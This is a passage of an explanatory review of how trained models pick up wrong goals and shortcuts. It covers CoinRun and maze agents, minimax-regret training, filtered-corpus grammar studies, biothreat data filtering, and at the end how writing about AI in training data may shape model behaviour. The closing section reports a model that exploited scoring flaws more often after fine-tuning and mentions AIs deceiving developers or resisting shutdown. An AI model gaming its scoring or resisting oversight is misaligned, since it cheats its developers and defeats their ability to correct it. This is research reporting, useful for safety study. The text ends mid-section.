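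To estimate the possible harm, they added an artificial mark to the images that was about as useful as these attributes, then reversed its relation to the diagnosis in the test images. The model's score fell by about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and real relations seldom reverse completely.

The researchers examined three health-record tasks concerned with stigmatising language about patients. In two of them, clinical specialty was more useful than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups of patients differently, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95 per cent of the paediatric patients were Black.

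An earlier version for images, *Data AUDIT* (2023), compared its scores with the behaviour of hundreds of trained models and reliably identified even nearly invisible artefacts that biased them. The audit can't determine whether an attribute is a shortcut or a legitimate reason for a diagnosis, so medical experts have to decide. It also doesn't measure how easy the disease itself is to detect, although Hermann and colleagues' results suggest that how strongly a model relies on a shortcut depends on the shortcut's availability relative to the core variable.

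The audit also covers only attributes that someone has recorded. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of a cancer clinic whose photographs often contain rulers, because staff use them to track tumour growth. The skin-lesion dataset has no entry for rulers, so the audit could find them only through a recorded attribute that also differs between clinics, such as image size.

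A low score doesn't mean that a model will work equally well for everyone. If a dataset contains very few patients with dark skin, skin colour can reveal little about the diagnoses in it, so the utility of skin colour will be low. A model trained on that dataset could still fail on dark skin because it had so few examples to learn from.

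## CoinRun and maze agents that learn the wrong goal

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, according to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game. An agent can earn this reward by looking for the coin or by just running right. Both strategies work in every level, so CoinRun, unlike Waterbirds, has no cases that distinguish them.

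### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 points for the coin. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged monsters and obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin on the way.

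An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A script that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also repeated the experiment and found that an agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible.

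The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply running right, so Langosco and colleagues let it pass through that wall. It kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall. The agent also has a *critic*, a component that estimates future reward during training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Two parts of the same agent, trained on the same levels, had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

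### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

Langosco and colleagues call this failure *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent in a new environment keeps its skills but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one rewarded in training. An agent that got stuck at the first obstacle would also score badly, but that would be a failure of skill. The reward was not at fault either, because the agent received points only for the coin.

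Their formal definition depends on whether an agent's path is more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking agents than under a mixture of fixed rules that link each observation to an action. They checked it on artificial paths in a small grid. For a path to the place where the goal used to be, the negative log probability (lower means more probable) was 14.1 under the goal-seeking mixture and 30 under the fixed rules. For a path that wandered at random, the figures were 72 and 69. This calculation is impractical for a game like CoinRun, so the diagnosis there depends on watching what the agent does.

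Shah and colleagues extend the definition to any learning system and add the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little further training. It isn't obvious that the CoinRun agent meets this condition, because it may hardly represent the coin.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask for help from an expert agent that had trained with randomly placed coins. When the agent asked whenever it was unsure of its next move, it mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, too late for the help to be useful. Asking at random moments worked better.

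The researchers then trained two more networks on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. One received the game's images and called 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other received only the first agent's internal activity. It called 6.1 per cent of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4 per cent when it was not, and tended to call near ledges, where coins often were.

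Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't seem to represent the coin at all. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because they didn't train a probe to find the coin and an agent that does well by asking for help near ledges doesn't much need to detect it. Still, the contrast with the Waterbirds networks is suggestive. Those networks could recognise birds even when no training examples separated the bird from its background, but they had been pretrained on ordinary photographs. The CoinRun agent was trained from scratch, and its reward never required it to see a coin.

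### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mixtures in which some levels had randomly placed coins. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, even though running right still earned the reward in the other 98 per cent. Larger shares reduced the failure further.

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind instead varied how far the coin could move. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. The team chose positions in steps of 10 per cent, so the coin was probably short of the far end in about two thirds of training levels. Such levels were common but differed only slightly from the usual level. In the 2 per cent experiment, they were rare but the coin could be anywhere, and that was also enough for the agent to learn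 to collect it.

Small changes to training were less effective in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, and these agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large. One possible reason is that going to the corner and searching nearby takes only a few extra steps, so an agent gains little by looking for the cheese from the start.

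Training can also lack variation over time. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields destroy monsters but earn nothing. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so collecting shields is sensible. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes after most of the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200 steps.

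In another maze, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Langosco and colleagues trained them with twice as many chests as keys, then tested them with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were useless. Keys had been scarce in training, so collecting every one had reduced the agents' reward very little, if at all.

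### Colour or shape

When two cues appear in every training level and always point to the reward, neither frequency nor predictivity can explain why an agent follows one rather than the other. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. The agent seems to prefer colour over shape.

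Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a simpler influence. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. After fixing this, they trained over 1,000 new agents. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many chose it and others chose the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the selection of levels.

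The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either one. An agent that uses the green grid can't detect a red line and goes to the yellow gem instead, while one that uses the red grid can't detect a green line. Much of what looked like a general preference for colour was an accident of which grid the agents learned to use in training. In one test, a measure of which grid they used explained 56 per cent of the variation in their apparent preference for colour.

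Brown and Young's more recent *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents tended to generalise by shape more than by colour. It trained 108 agents to find objects such as red crosses and black rings, either one object or two in succession, and then had them choose between the objects in 276 pairs. The shapes were different from those in the earlier mazes and the images were larger, so the results don't directly conflict. But Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, which is a weakness given how much the seed affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results.

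Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. They explain this with a model in which an object's value to the agent is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the goal object's value until it reaches a target.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
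| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the second row, red already supplies half of the target when the second stage begins, so the diamond shape gains less value. The agent should then prefer a black cross to a black diamond, even though its latest training rewarded diamonds. The real agents showed the same general pattern, in which a feature shared by both goals gained value and the new feature gained less than it would have alone. A version of the model that ignored the order of the two stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so order explained fairly little of the variation in preferences.

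### Why average reward can miss the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the problem by comparing the true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a *proxy goal*, such as reaching the corner. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal earns a return on the true goal that is more than *C* below the maximum. A maze with cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

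Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their larger share in deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing. Let V<sub>train</sub>(π) and V<sub>deploy</sub>(π) be the average true return of a policy π in each, scaled so that returns lie between 0 and 1. Real training only gets close to the best possible average, so let ε be the shortfall that it tolerates. Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is best for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both

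V<sub>train</sub>(π) ≥ max V<sub>train</sub> − ε

and

V<sub>deploy</sub>(π) < max V<sub>deploy</sub> − βC.

A policy that always pursues the proxy goal loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most α.

Suppose 1 training level in 1,000 is distinguishing, so α = 0.001. Ignoring the true goal then lowers the average return by at most 0.001. If training is accurate only to 0.01, the difference between this policy and the best one is too small to detect. But if every level in deployment is distinguishing and *C* is 0.8, the same policy can lose more than 0.8 there. The effect on training is again the product of frequency and benefit, measured in reward instead of a language model's loss.

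The theorem shows that the failure can happen, but doesn't show that it will. Many other policies are also within 0.01 of the best, including the one that always goes to the cheese. Which of these policies training finds depends on how easy each is to learn, and the theorem makes no assumption about that.

A larger α does rule out more policies. A policy that loses more than 0.8 in every distinguishing level has an average loss of more than 0.8α, so it can't be within 0.01 of the best once α reaches 0.0125. Even then, a policy could stay within 0.01 by pursuing the true goal in most distinguishing levels and failing in the rest.

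### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

An agent's *regret* in a level is the best possible return minus the agent's own:

G(π, level) = max V(level) − V(π, level).

Training for *minimax regret* aims to find the policy whose highest regret is as low as possible. In effect, an adversary repeatedly picks the levels where the agent has the most regret, and the agent trains on them. In the example above, a policy that always goes to the corner has an average regret of at most 0.001 on the training mixture. If an adversary chooses only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the policy's regret rises above 0.8.

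Theorem 2 states that if a policy's highest regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, then

V<sub>deploy</sub>(π) ≥ max V<sub>deploy</sub> − ε

for any mixture of the available levels in deployment. The share α doesn't appear, because the adversary can choose a level however rare it is in the original mixture. The result holds because the agent sees the whole level, so a single policy can in principle act perfectly in all of them. The lowest achievable maximum regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it loses at most ε in any level. If the agent sees only part of each level, the guarantee can be weaker.

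Choosing the levels with the lowest return, rather than the highest regret, fails when some levels are impossible. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in a maze, the adversary filled most of its collection with levels in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, and the agents didn't learn to handle even ordinary levels. An impossible level has zero regret because no policy could do better, so an adversary that selects for high regret would not favor it.

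### How rare distinguishing levels can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid worlds based on the earlier mazes. In the first, the cheese is usually in a corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and reaching the dish is the proxy goal. In the third, training levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent and also tried 0 and 100 per cent.

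They compared training on a fixed mixture with two kinds of adversary. The simpler one, PLR<sup>⊥</sup>, draws levels from the same mixture, stores the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent on those. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, so it can turn one rare level into many similar ones.

An adversary needs the best possible return in a level to calculate regret. The researchers either computed this return exactly, which is feasible in such simple mazes, or estimated it from the best return any agent had achieved in that level during training.

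| Environment | Share at which training on a fixed mixture generally succeeded | Results with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | All versions succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Succeeded at lower shares than the fixed mixture |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | ACCEL succeeded at every share above zero with exact regret, but did worse than the fixed mixture with estimated regret |

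With exact regret, ACCEL was robust in all three environments, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing. A run of 200 million steps draws about 1.6 million levels, so only about 16 would be distinguishing. Some trained agents still had blind spots, places in the maze where they failed to find the cheese.

The poor result with keys and chests came from the regret estimates. In a level with few chests, an agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance, so the best return found so far can be far below what is possible. The level then appears to have low regret, and the adversary does not select it. Exact regret is rarely available outside simple mazes, so this failure is probably more representative of current methods.

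The 2 per cent share that was enough in CoinRun falls between the thresholds for the fixed mixture, but Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller share above zero, so CoinRun's own threshold may be lower. There is no reason to expect a universal figure, because the number of distinguishing cases an agent needs depends on how easy the proxy is to detect. In the dish environment, the agent received six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, which made the dish more available in Hermann and colleagues' sense. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues supplied only one copy of each, even agents trained on a fixed mixture were fairly robust with very few distinguishing levels. Extra copies of the dish's position made those agents much more likely to fail.

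Longer training helped a little. When 0.1 per cent of the levels in the dish environment were distinguishing levels, agents trained on a fixed mixture gradually stopped making the mistake after 200 million steps. This fits Theorem 1, since more training should reduce ε. When distinguishing levels were rarer, agents trained on a fixed mixture for 1.5 billion steps were still less robust than agents trained with most of the adversarial methods for 200 million.

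### When the levels or the reward are missing

Minimax regret can correct a wrong goal only if the adversary can reach levels that distinguish it from the intended goal. When the training mixture contained no such levels, the standard version of ACCEL failed because it could move walls but not the cheese, while a version that could also move the cheese succeeded. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't assume that the developer knows the proxy goal in advance, but someone still has to build a simulator in which the relevant variable can change.

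Developers can easily vary the position of a coin during training, but it is much harder to vary conditions that nobody thinks of as variable. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic on a user who always met her friends in restaurants. It might learn to book restaurants rather than to arrange the meetings she prefers, and no one could tell the difference from its training. They point out that developers often fail to include the right kinds of variety even for image classifiers, which are a much simpler case. They also acknowledge that researchers designed many of the known examples to produce this failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it occurs in practice.

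Second, the reward must be correct in the distinguishing levels, but reward functions are most likely to be wrong in unusual situations. Suppose a programming error rewarded the agent for reaching the end wall instead of the coin whenever the coin was somewhere else. Every level with a moved coin would then train the agent to run past it. An adversary would make this worse, because an agent that stopped for the coin would have high regret under the faulty reward, so the adversary would choose more such levels. Theorem 2 would still hold, but it would apply to the faulty reward instead of the intended one.

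Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 levels with moved coins but gave it no rewards there. The agent produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person would choose between them by looking at an example of each. After further training on the coin reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of test levels, up from 59.13 per cent. Outsiders can't easily check this result because the algorithm is proprietary and some of the researchers work for the company behind it. The method also needs levels in which the coin has moved and a person who knows which goal is right.

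## What models learn when material is removed from the corpus

A CoinRun agent trained only on levels with the coin in its usual place doesn't learn to look for the coin. Language models often cope better with missing examples. They can get a grammatical rule right even after researchers have deleted all the *direct evidence* for it that they could find, meaning examples of the rule itself, because other sentences in the corpus provide *indirect evidence*. But when researchers deleted a body of technical knowledge, the models mostly lacked that knowledge.

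### Deleting a grammatical construction

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues introduced filtered corpus training in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence* (2024). For each of fifteen constructions, they wrote a filter to detect it, deleted every sentence the filter caught from a corpus of Wikipedia text, trained new models on the rest, and tested the models on the missing construction. They used both transformers (the design behind current language models) and LSTMs (an older design). The constructions included passives, agreement between subject and verb, reflexives such as "themselves", and words such as "ever" that need a negation or something similar nearby.

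Each test item is a pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

One of the pairs is "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "A sketch of lights don't appear". A model could have learned that a verb agrees with its subject, or that it agrees with the nearest noun before it. The two rules give the same verb form in a short sentence such as "The dress crumples", but they conflict after "A sketch of lights", where the subject is "sketch" and the nearest noun is "lights". The filter deletes every sentence with a prepositional phrase between the subject and the verb. These sentences make up about 18 per cent of the corpus, and many of them distinguish the two rules. But the filter leaves sentences such as "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer", where a relative clause separates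 the subject from its verb. These also distinguish the two rules, so a model can still learn the right one.

In a follow-up study, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the filters and the transformers. They describe the effects of deleting all the direct evidence as generally modest. For three of the fifteen constructions, however, the filter deletes only sentences that use particular words from the test. A model tested on "this sketch" may still have read "those products", so it only has to extend a familiar construction to new words.

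### Learning "a beautiful five days"

The phrase "a beautiful five days" is odd English, because "a" goes with a plural noun and the adjective comes before the number, and phrases like it are rare. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found 2,448 of them in a corpus of 100 million words, or about one in every 5,000 utterances. They trained small models on the corpus with and without these phrases, then tested the models on phrases of the same type that did not occur in the corpus.

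A model got a test item right only if it ranked the correct phrase, such as "a beautiful five days", above four faulty versions: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". Guessing would succeed 6.25 per cent of the time. Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70 per cent. Models trained without the 2,448 phrases scored 47 per cent, so they had learned much of the pattern from other text.

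Misra and Mahowald also replaced the phrases with scrambled ones in the order "five beautiful a days". The resulting models scored about 37 per cent on the scrambled pattern, which they had seen thousands of times, and about 43 per cent on the correct one, which they had not seen. They apparently learned the correct pattern better from other English sentences than they learned the scrambled one from direct examples.

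The search could have missed some phrases. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, it found 17 of 18, and the one it missed seemed to be a typing error. The researchers also replaced 300 of the phrases with scrambled ones to test whether so few examples could teach a pattern. Accuracy hardly changed on either pattern. This result is reassuring but imperfect, because more than 2,000 correct phrases remained to offset the scrambled ones, while the filtered corpus would have had nothing similar to offset any phrases the search missed.

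To find out what the models learned from, the researchers also deleted related material and measured the probability the models assigned to the correct phrases, adjusting for the frequency of the individual words.

| Material deleted along with the phrases | Cases in the corpus | Effect on unseen phrases |
|---|---|---|
| "The usual forty dollars fine" and similar | 15,781 | Almost none |
| "A few plums" and similar | 55,373 | Large drop |
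| "A few plums" and "6 months is a long time" together | 62,744 | Large drop |
| Enough text to make numbers as common as adjectives after "a" or "an" | 571,874 | Large drop |
| Random text of the same amount as in the row above | 571,874 | Smaller than the large drops |

"A few plums" puts "a" before a plural noun, and "6 months is a long time" treats a plural amount as a single thing. Phrases like these are about 26 times as common as the ones they help a model to learn. The result for adjectives and numbers has a simpler explanation. In the full corpus, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do, so a model could prefer "a beautiful five days" to "a five beautiful days" without any grasp of the construction. This deletion also affected a statistical model that only counts sequences of up to four words. But that model got none of the test items fully right, so such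 counts can't account for everything the neural networks learned.

Direct examples still helped a great deal. When the corpus contained them, deleting the related phrases made much less difference. Variety also mattered. The researchers split the 2,448 phrases into two equal halves, one with many different words in each position and one with few. Models generally learned the construction better from the varied half, so the number of examples is only part of what determines whether a model learns a pattern.

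### Tracing the indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which phrases might help and then test their guesses. Dai and colleagues ranked every sentence in the corpus instead, using *influence functions*. An influence function estimates how much a trained model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less, without retraining the model. If *f* measures the model's error on the test pairs, the estimated change in *f* from removing sentence *i* is

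(1/N) q<sup>T</sup>H<sup>−1</sup>g<sub>i</sub>.

Here N is the number of training sentences, and g<sub>i</sub> is the gradient of the loss on sentence *i*, which determines how training on that sentence changes the parameters. The vector q is the gradient of *f*, and H describes how the average training loss curves around the model's current parameters. A sentence gets a high score if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that reduces errors on the test pairs. The researchers approximated H, which is far too large to compute exactly, and rescaled the scores so that sentences with big gradients would not dominate.

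For each of Patil and colleagues' fifteen constructions, they set aside the sentences that the filter caught and selected the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus. They then retrained the models without these sentences. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. They used one set of test pairs to choose the sentences and another to measure the result.

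| Construction | Full corpus | Without random sentences | Without indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This goose isn't bothering Edward" | 92.6% | 93.1% | 89.9% |
| "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" | 90.1% | 90.1% | 80.4% |
| "Only Bill would ever complain" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% |

Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did, by a median of about 12 percentage points. This held for all fifteen constructions and in all five models trained on each. Removing the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test pairs had little effect in most cases, so shared vocabulary alone does not explain the effect of the indirect evidence. That evidence was also fairly specific to its construction. Removing a construction's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4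 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing another construction's.

The largest drops need careful interpretation. A score of 6.3 per cent means these models had come to prefer the wrong sentence almost every time, whereas guessing would give about 50 per cent. The method removes the sentences that most favour the right answer and leaves those that favour the wrong one, which can push a model that never had a firm rule towards the wrong answer. Models trained on the full corpus scored only 55.4 per cent on this construction, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the removal may merely shift preferences among the test's sentence templates. The ten-point fall for "A sketch of lights" is better evidence, because models trained on the full corpus had clearly learned that rule.

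Many of the influential sentences share part of the missing structure. One test pair contrasts "themselves" with "itself" after a long subject that contains a relative clause. An influential sentence for this pair was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the reflexive and the plural subject but a prepositional phrase instead of the relative clause. For eleven constructions, the researchers could measure how many of the filter's structural conditions each sentence met. The indirect evidence met them at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences.

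Direct evidence was still more influential relative to its frequency. For sentences such as "There aren't many lights darkening", it makes up 1.2 per cent of the corpus but about 90 of the 100 most influential sentences. Its share of the top 60,000 is only 15 per cent. An example of the construction itself tends to rank higher than a related sentence, but related sentences are so numerous that together they can matter more. The total effect again depends on how often each kind of sentence relevant to the rule appears and how much each example helps.

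The retraining is good evidence that these 60,000 sentences matter as a group, but it doesn't show that any single sentence matters. Influence functions can also miss redundant sentences that matter only if all of them are removed. Nobody checked a sample by hand for direct examples that the filters had missed. The models had 67 million parameters and were trained only on Wikipedia, and larger models may draw on less similar text. Dai and colleagues also cite several studies in which models generalised weakly or not at all from indirect evidence. Their own models, trained on the full corpus, scored only 31 per cent on pairs such as "Should I ever join?" and "I should ever join", so even a corpus with some direct evidence doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the rule.

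### Documents that show how and documents that give the answer

The same technique can trace what a larger model draws on to solve a problem. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For every question, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by influence on the model's answer.

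They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer itself. With the 7B model, they found it for 55 per cent of the factual questions and 7.4 per cent of the mathematical ones. With the 35B model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. The most influential documents for the slope questions often contained a formula or code for calculating a slope. At least one such document was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model.

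The missing mathematical answers are weaker evidence than they seem. The 5 million documents are a small sample of the pretraining data and rarely include a complete worked answer to a particular sum. When Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample for the 20 arithmetic questions, they found individual steps for 13 of them but a full answer for only one. A document that isn't in the sample can't rank highly, so the models might rely on answers elsewhere in their training data.

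Comparing the rankings for different questions provides a better argument. Documents that were influential for one slope question tended to be influential for others with different numbers. Most factual questions had no such overlap. Neither did most control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, so similar wording alone does not explain the overlap. This pattern would be expected if the models had learned a method from documents that use it. A slope calculation with new numbers would then resemble "a beautiful five days" in a filtered corpus, because the particular case may be missing but the corpus contains many others that require the same operation.

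This evidence is less direct than the grammar experiments because nobody retrained the two models without the influential documents. But in a smaller experiment, the researchers showed that removing high-ranking documents from a 7B model's fine-tuning data lowered its accuracy more than removing random ones.

### Removing a technical subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats, which a developer might not want a model to know about. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without this text. They then measured the models' knowledge with a public set of questions, a harmless stand-in for the dangerous material.

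The simplest filter deleted any document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. This removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage. A more selective version passed the flagged documents to a classifier, a small model trained to recognise the target subject, and deleted only those it identified as being on that subject. Models trained on filtered data were given some of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

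The researchers tested knowledge in two ways. The first was ordinary multiple choice, excluding questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The second presented each option to the model separately and counted the one it gave the highest probability, after adjusting for length, as its choice. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on both.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | Average of four general tests |
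|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list, then classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the answer options were scored separately, the filtered models scored at about chance. Filtering lowered general ability by at most half a point, and the more selective filters raised it slightly. The unfiltered model scored only about 11 points above chance on this test, so there was little knowledge for the filters to remove.

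The filtered models may have earned their remaining 34 or 35 per cent on multiple choice by piecing together facts from other biology, or partly by guessing from cues in the questions. Evidence for guessing comes from an experiment in which the researchers gave some filtered models synthetic documents with deliberately false information about the subject, hoping to suppress the knowledge further. The models' scores often went up. False documents should not teach right answers, so the researchers suspect that this text made the models better at using such cues.

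Other results suggest that the knowledge was absent rather than hidden. When models had been trained normally and then had the knowledge suppressed, fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the suppression, but the same fine-tuning left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models were also much more resistant when the researchers deliberately trained them on the subject, through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Information that a model represents but doesn't use should be easier to recover.

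In a further test of 1,000 questions, the researchers put a short passage containing the answer in the prompt, and the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. The filtered models could still read a technical passage and apply it, presumably because so much other text teaches that skill. Filtering alone is therefore a weak safeguard for a model that can search for documents, and the researchers recommend combining it with other defences.

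### How much the remaining text can supply

An obvious explanation for the difference is that a model can recover a rule from related data, but not an arbitrary fact. No amount of other text could help a model guess the random birth dates in Gu and colleagues' invented biographies. Subject-verb agreement, by contrast, follows the same rules in millions of sentences, so a model that has learned them from some sentences needs little more to handle the others.

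But these studies differ in the breadth of their filters as well as the kind of content. The grammar filters removed one construction and left related ones in place, while *Deep Ignorance* removed a whole subject, so the effect could come from breadth. A fair comparison requires a narrow and a broad deletion for each kind of content, and results already exist for all four combinations.

| | Narrow deletion | Broad deletion |
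|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Modest losses for most constructions; from 70 to 47 per cent for "a beautiful five days" | Correct phrases became less probable still when related phrases were missing too |
| Facts | OLMo 2 still learned many facts without the documents that mentioned both subject and object | OLMo 2 stopped learning the facts without the documents that mentioned either; near chance in *Deep Ignorance* when options were scored separately |

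The row on facts draws on Nadkarni and colleagues' experiments with altered pretraining text. Breadth matters for both kinds of content, but real facts are also less arbitrary than random birth dates. A page about French ministries may never state that Paris is the capital, but it makes any other city a much worse guess. A better explanation is therefore that a model can recover missing material to the extent that the remaining text carries information about it. That text usually carries much more information about a rule than about an isolated fact.

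The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and measures, and OLMo 2 had already been trained on other text before the altered stretch. The test in *Deep Ignorance* also measures mainly factual knowledge, so it can't show whether a filtered model could infer a missing method from similar methods in permitted text. The results of Ruis and colleagues suggest this might sometimes be possible.

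Nor is a rule always recoverable: without enough direct examples, small models failed to learn Chan and colleagues' country comparisons and Gu and colleagues' slope procedure. Indirect evidence has to be plentiful enough to affect training, just as direct evidence does. (In the grammar experiments this evidence also consists of sentences that use a rule, which is different from text that merely describes one.)

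Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, the models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, but not a general tendency such as complying with harmful requests, which requires no precise knowledge. One possible reason, supported by indirect evidence, is that almost any text in which someone asks for something and gets it could teach a model to comply, and a filter for toxic language would not remove such text. The hypothesis is untested, but it matters for proposals to filter out writing about AI, because they are meant to change how a model behaves.

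## How writing about AI in the training data changes a model's choices

Web text includes a lot of writing about AI, such as novels in which machines turn on people and research papers on how that might happen. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that a model trained to predict such text may adopt the bad goals it describes, an effect called *self-fulfilling misalignment*. Misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving developers or resisting shutdown, goes against what the developers intend. Developers usually tell a finished model that it is an AI assistant, so if the AIs in its training text mostly lie when lying is useful, the model is likely to do the same.

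The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that writing about AI in the pretraining data is unlikely to matter much, because post-training shapes a model's behaviour more than pretraining does. It discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Claude on invented documents about Claude exploiting flaws in how its tasks are scored. Claude then exploited such flaws more often, but fairly simple post-training mostly removed the tendency. Fine-tuning on these documents also probably affected Claude more than the same text scattered through a huge corpus would have.

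### Four versions of the training data

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, scattered text about AI through the training corpus. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The models' training data differed in what it contained about AI.

| Model | Change to the training data |
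|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None |
| Filtered | Most text about AI removed |
| Misalignment upsampled | About 1% added documents in which AIs take misaligned actions |
| Alignment upsampled | About 1% added documents in which AIs take aligned actions |

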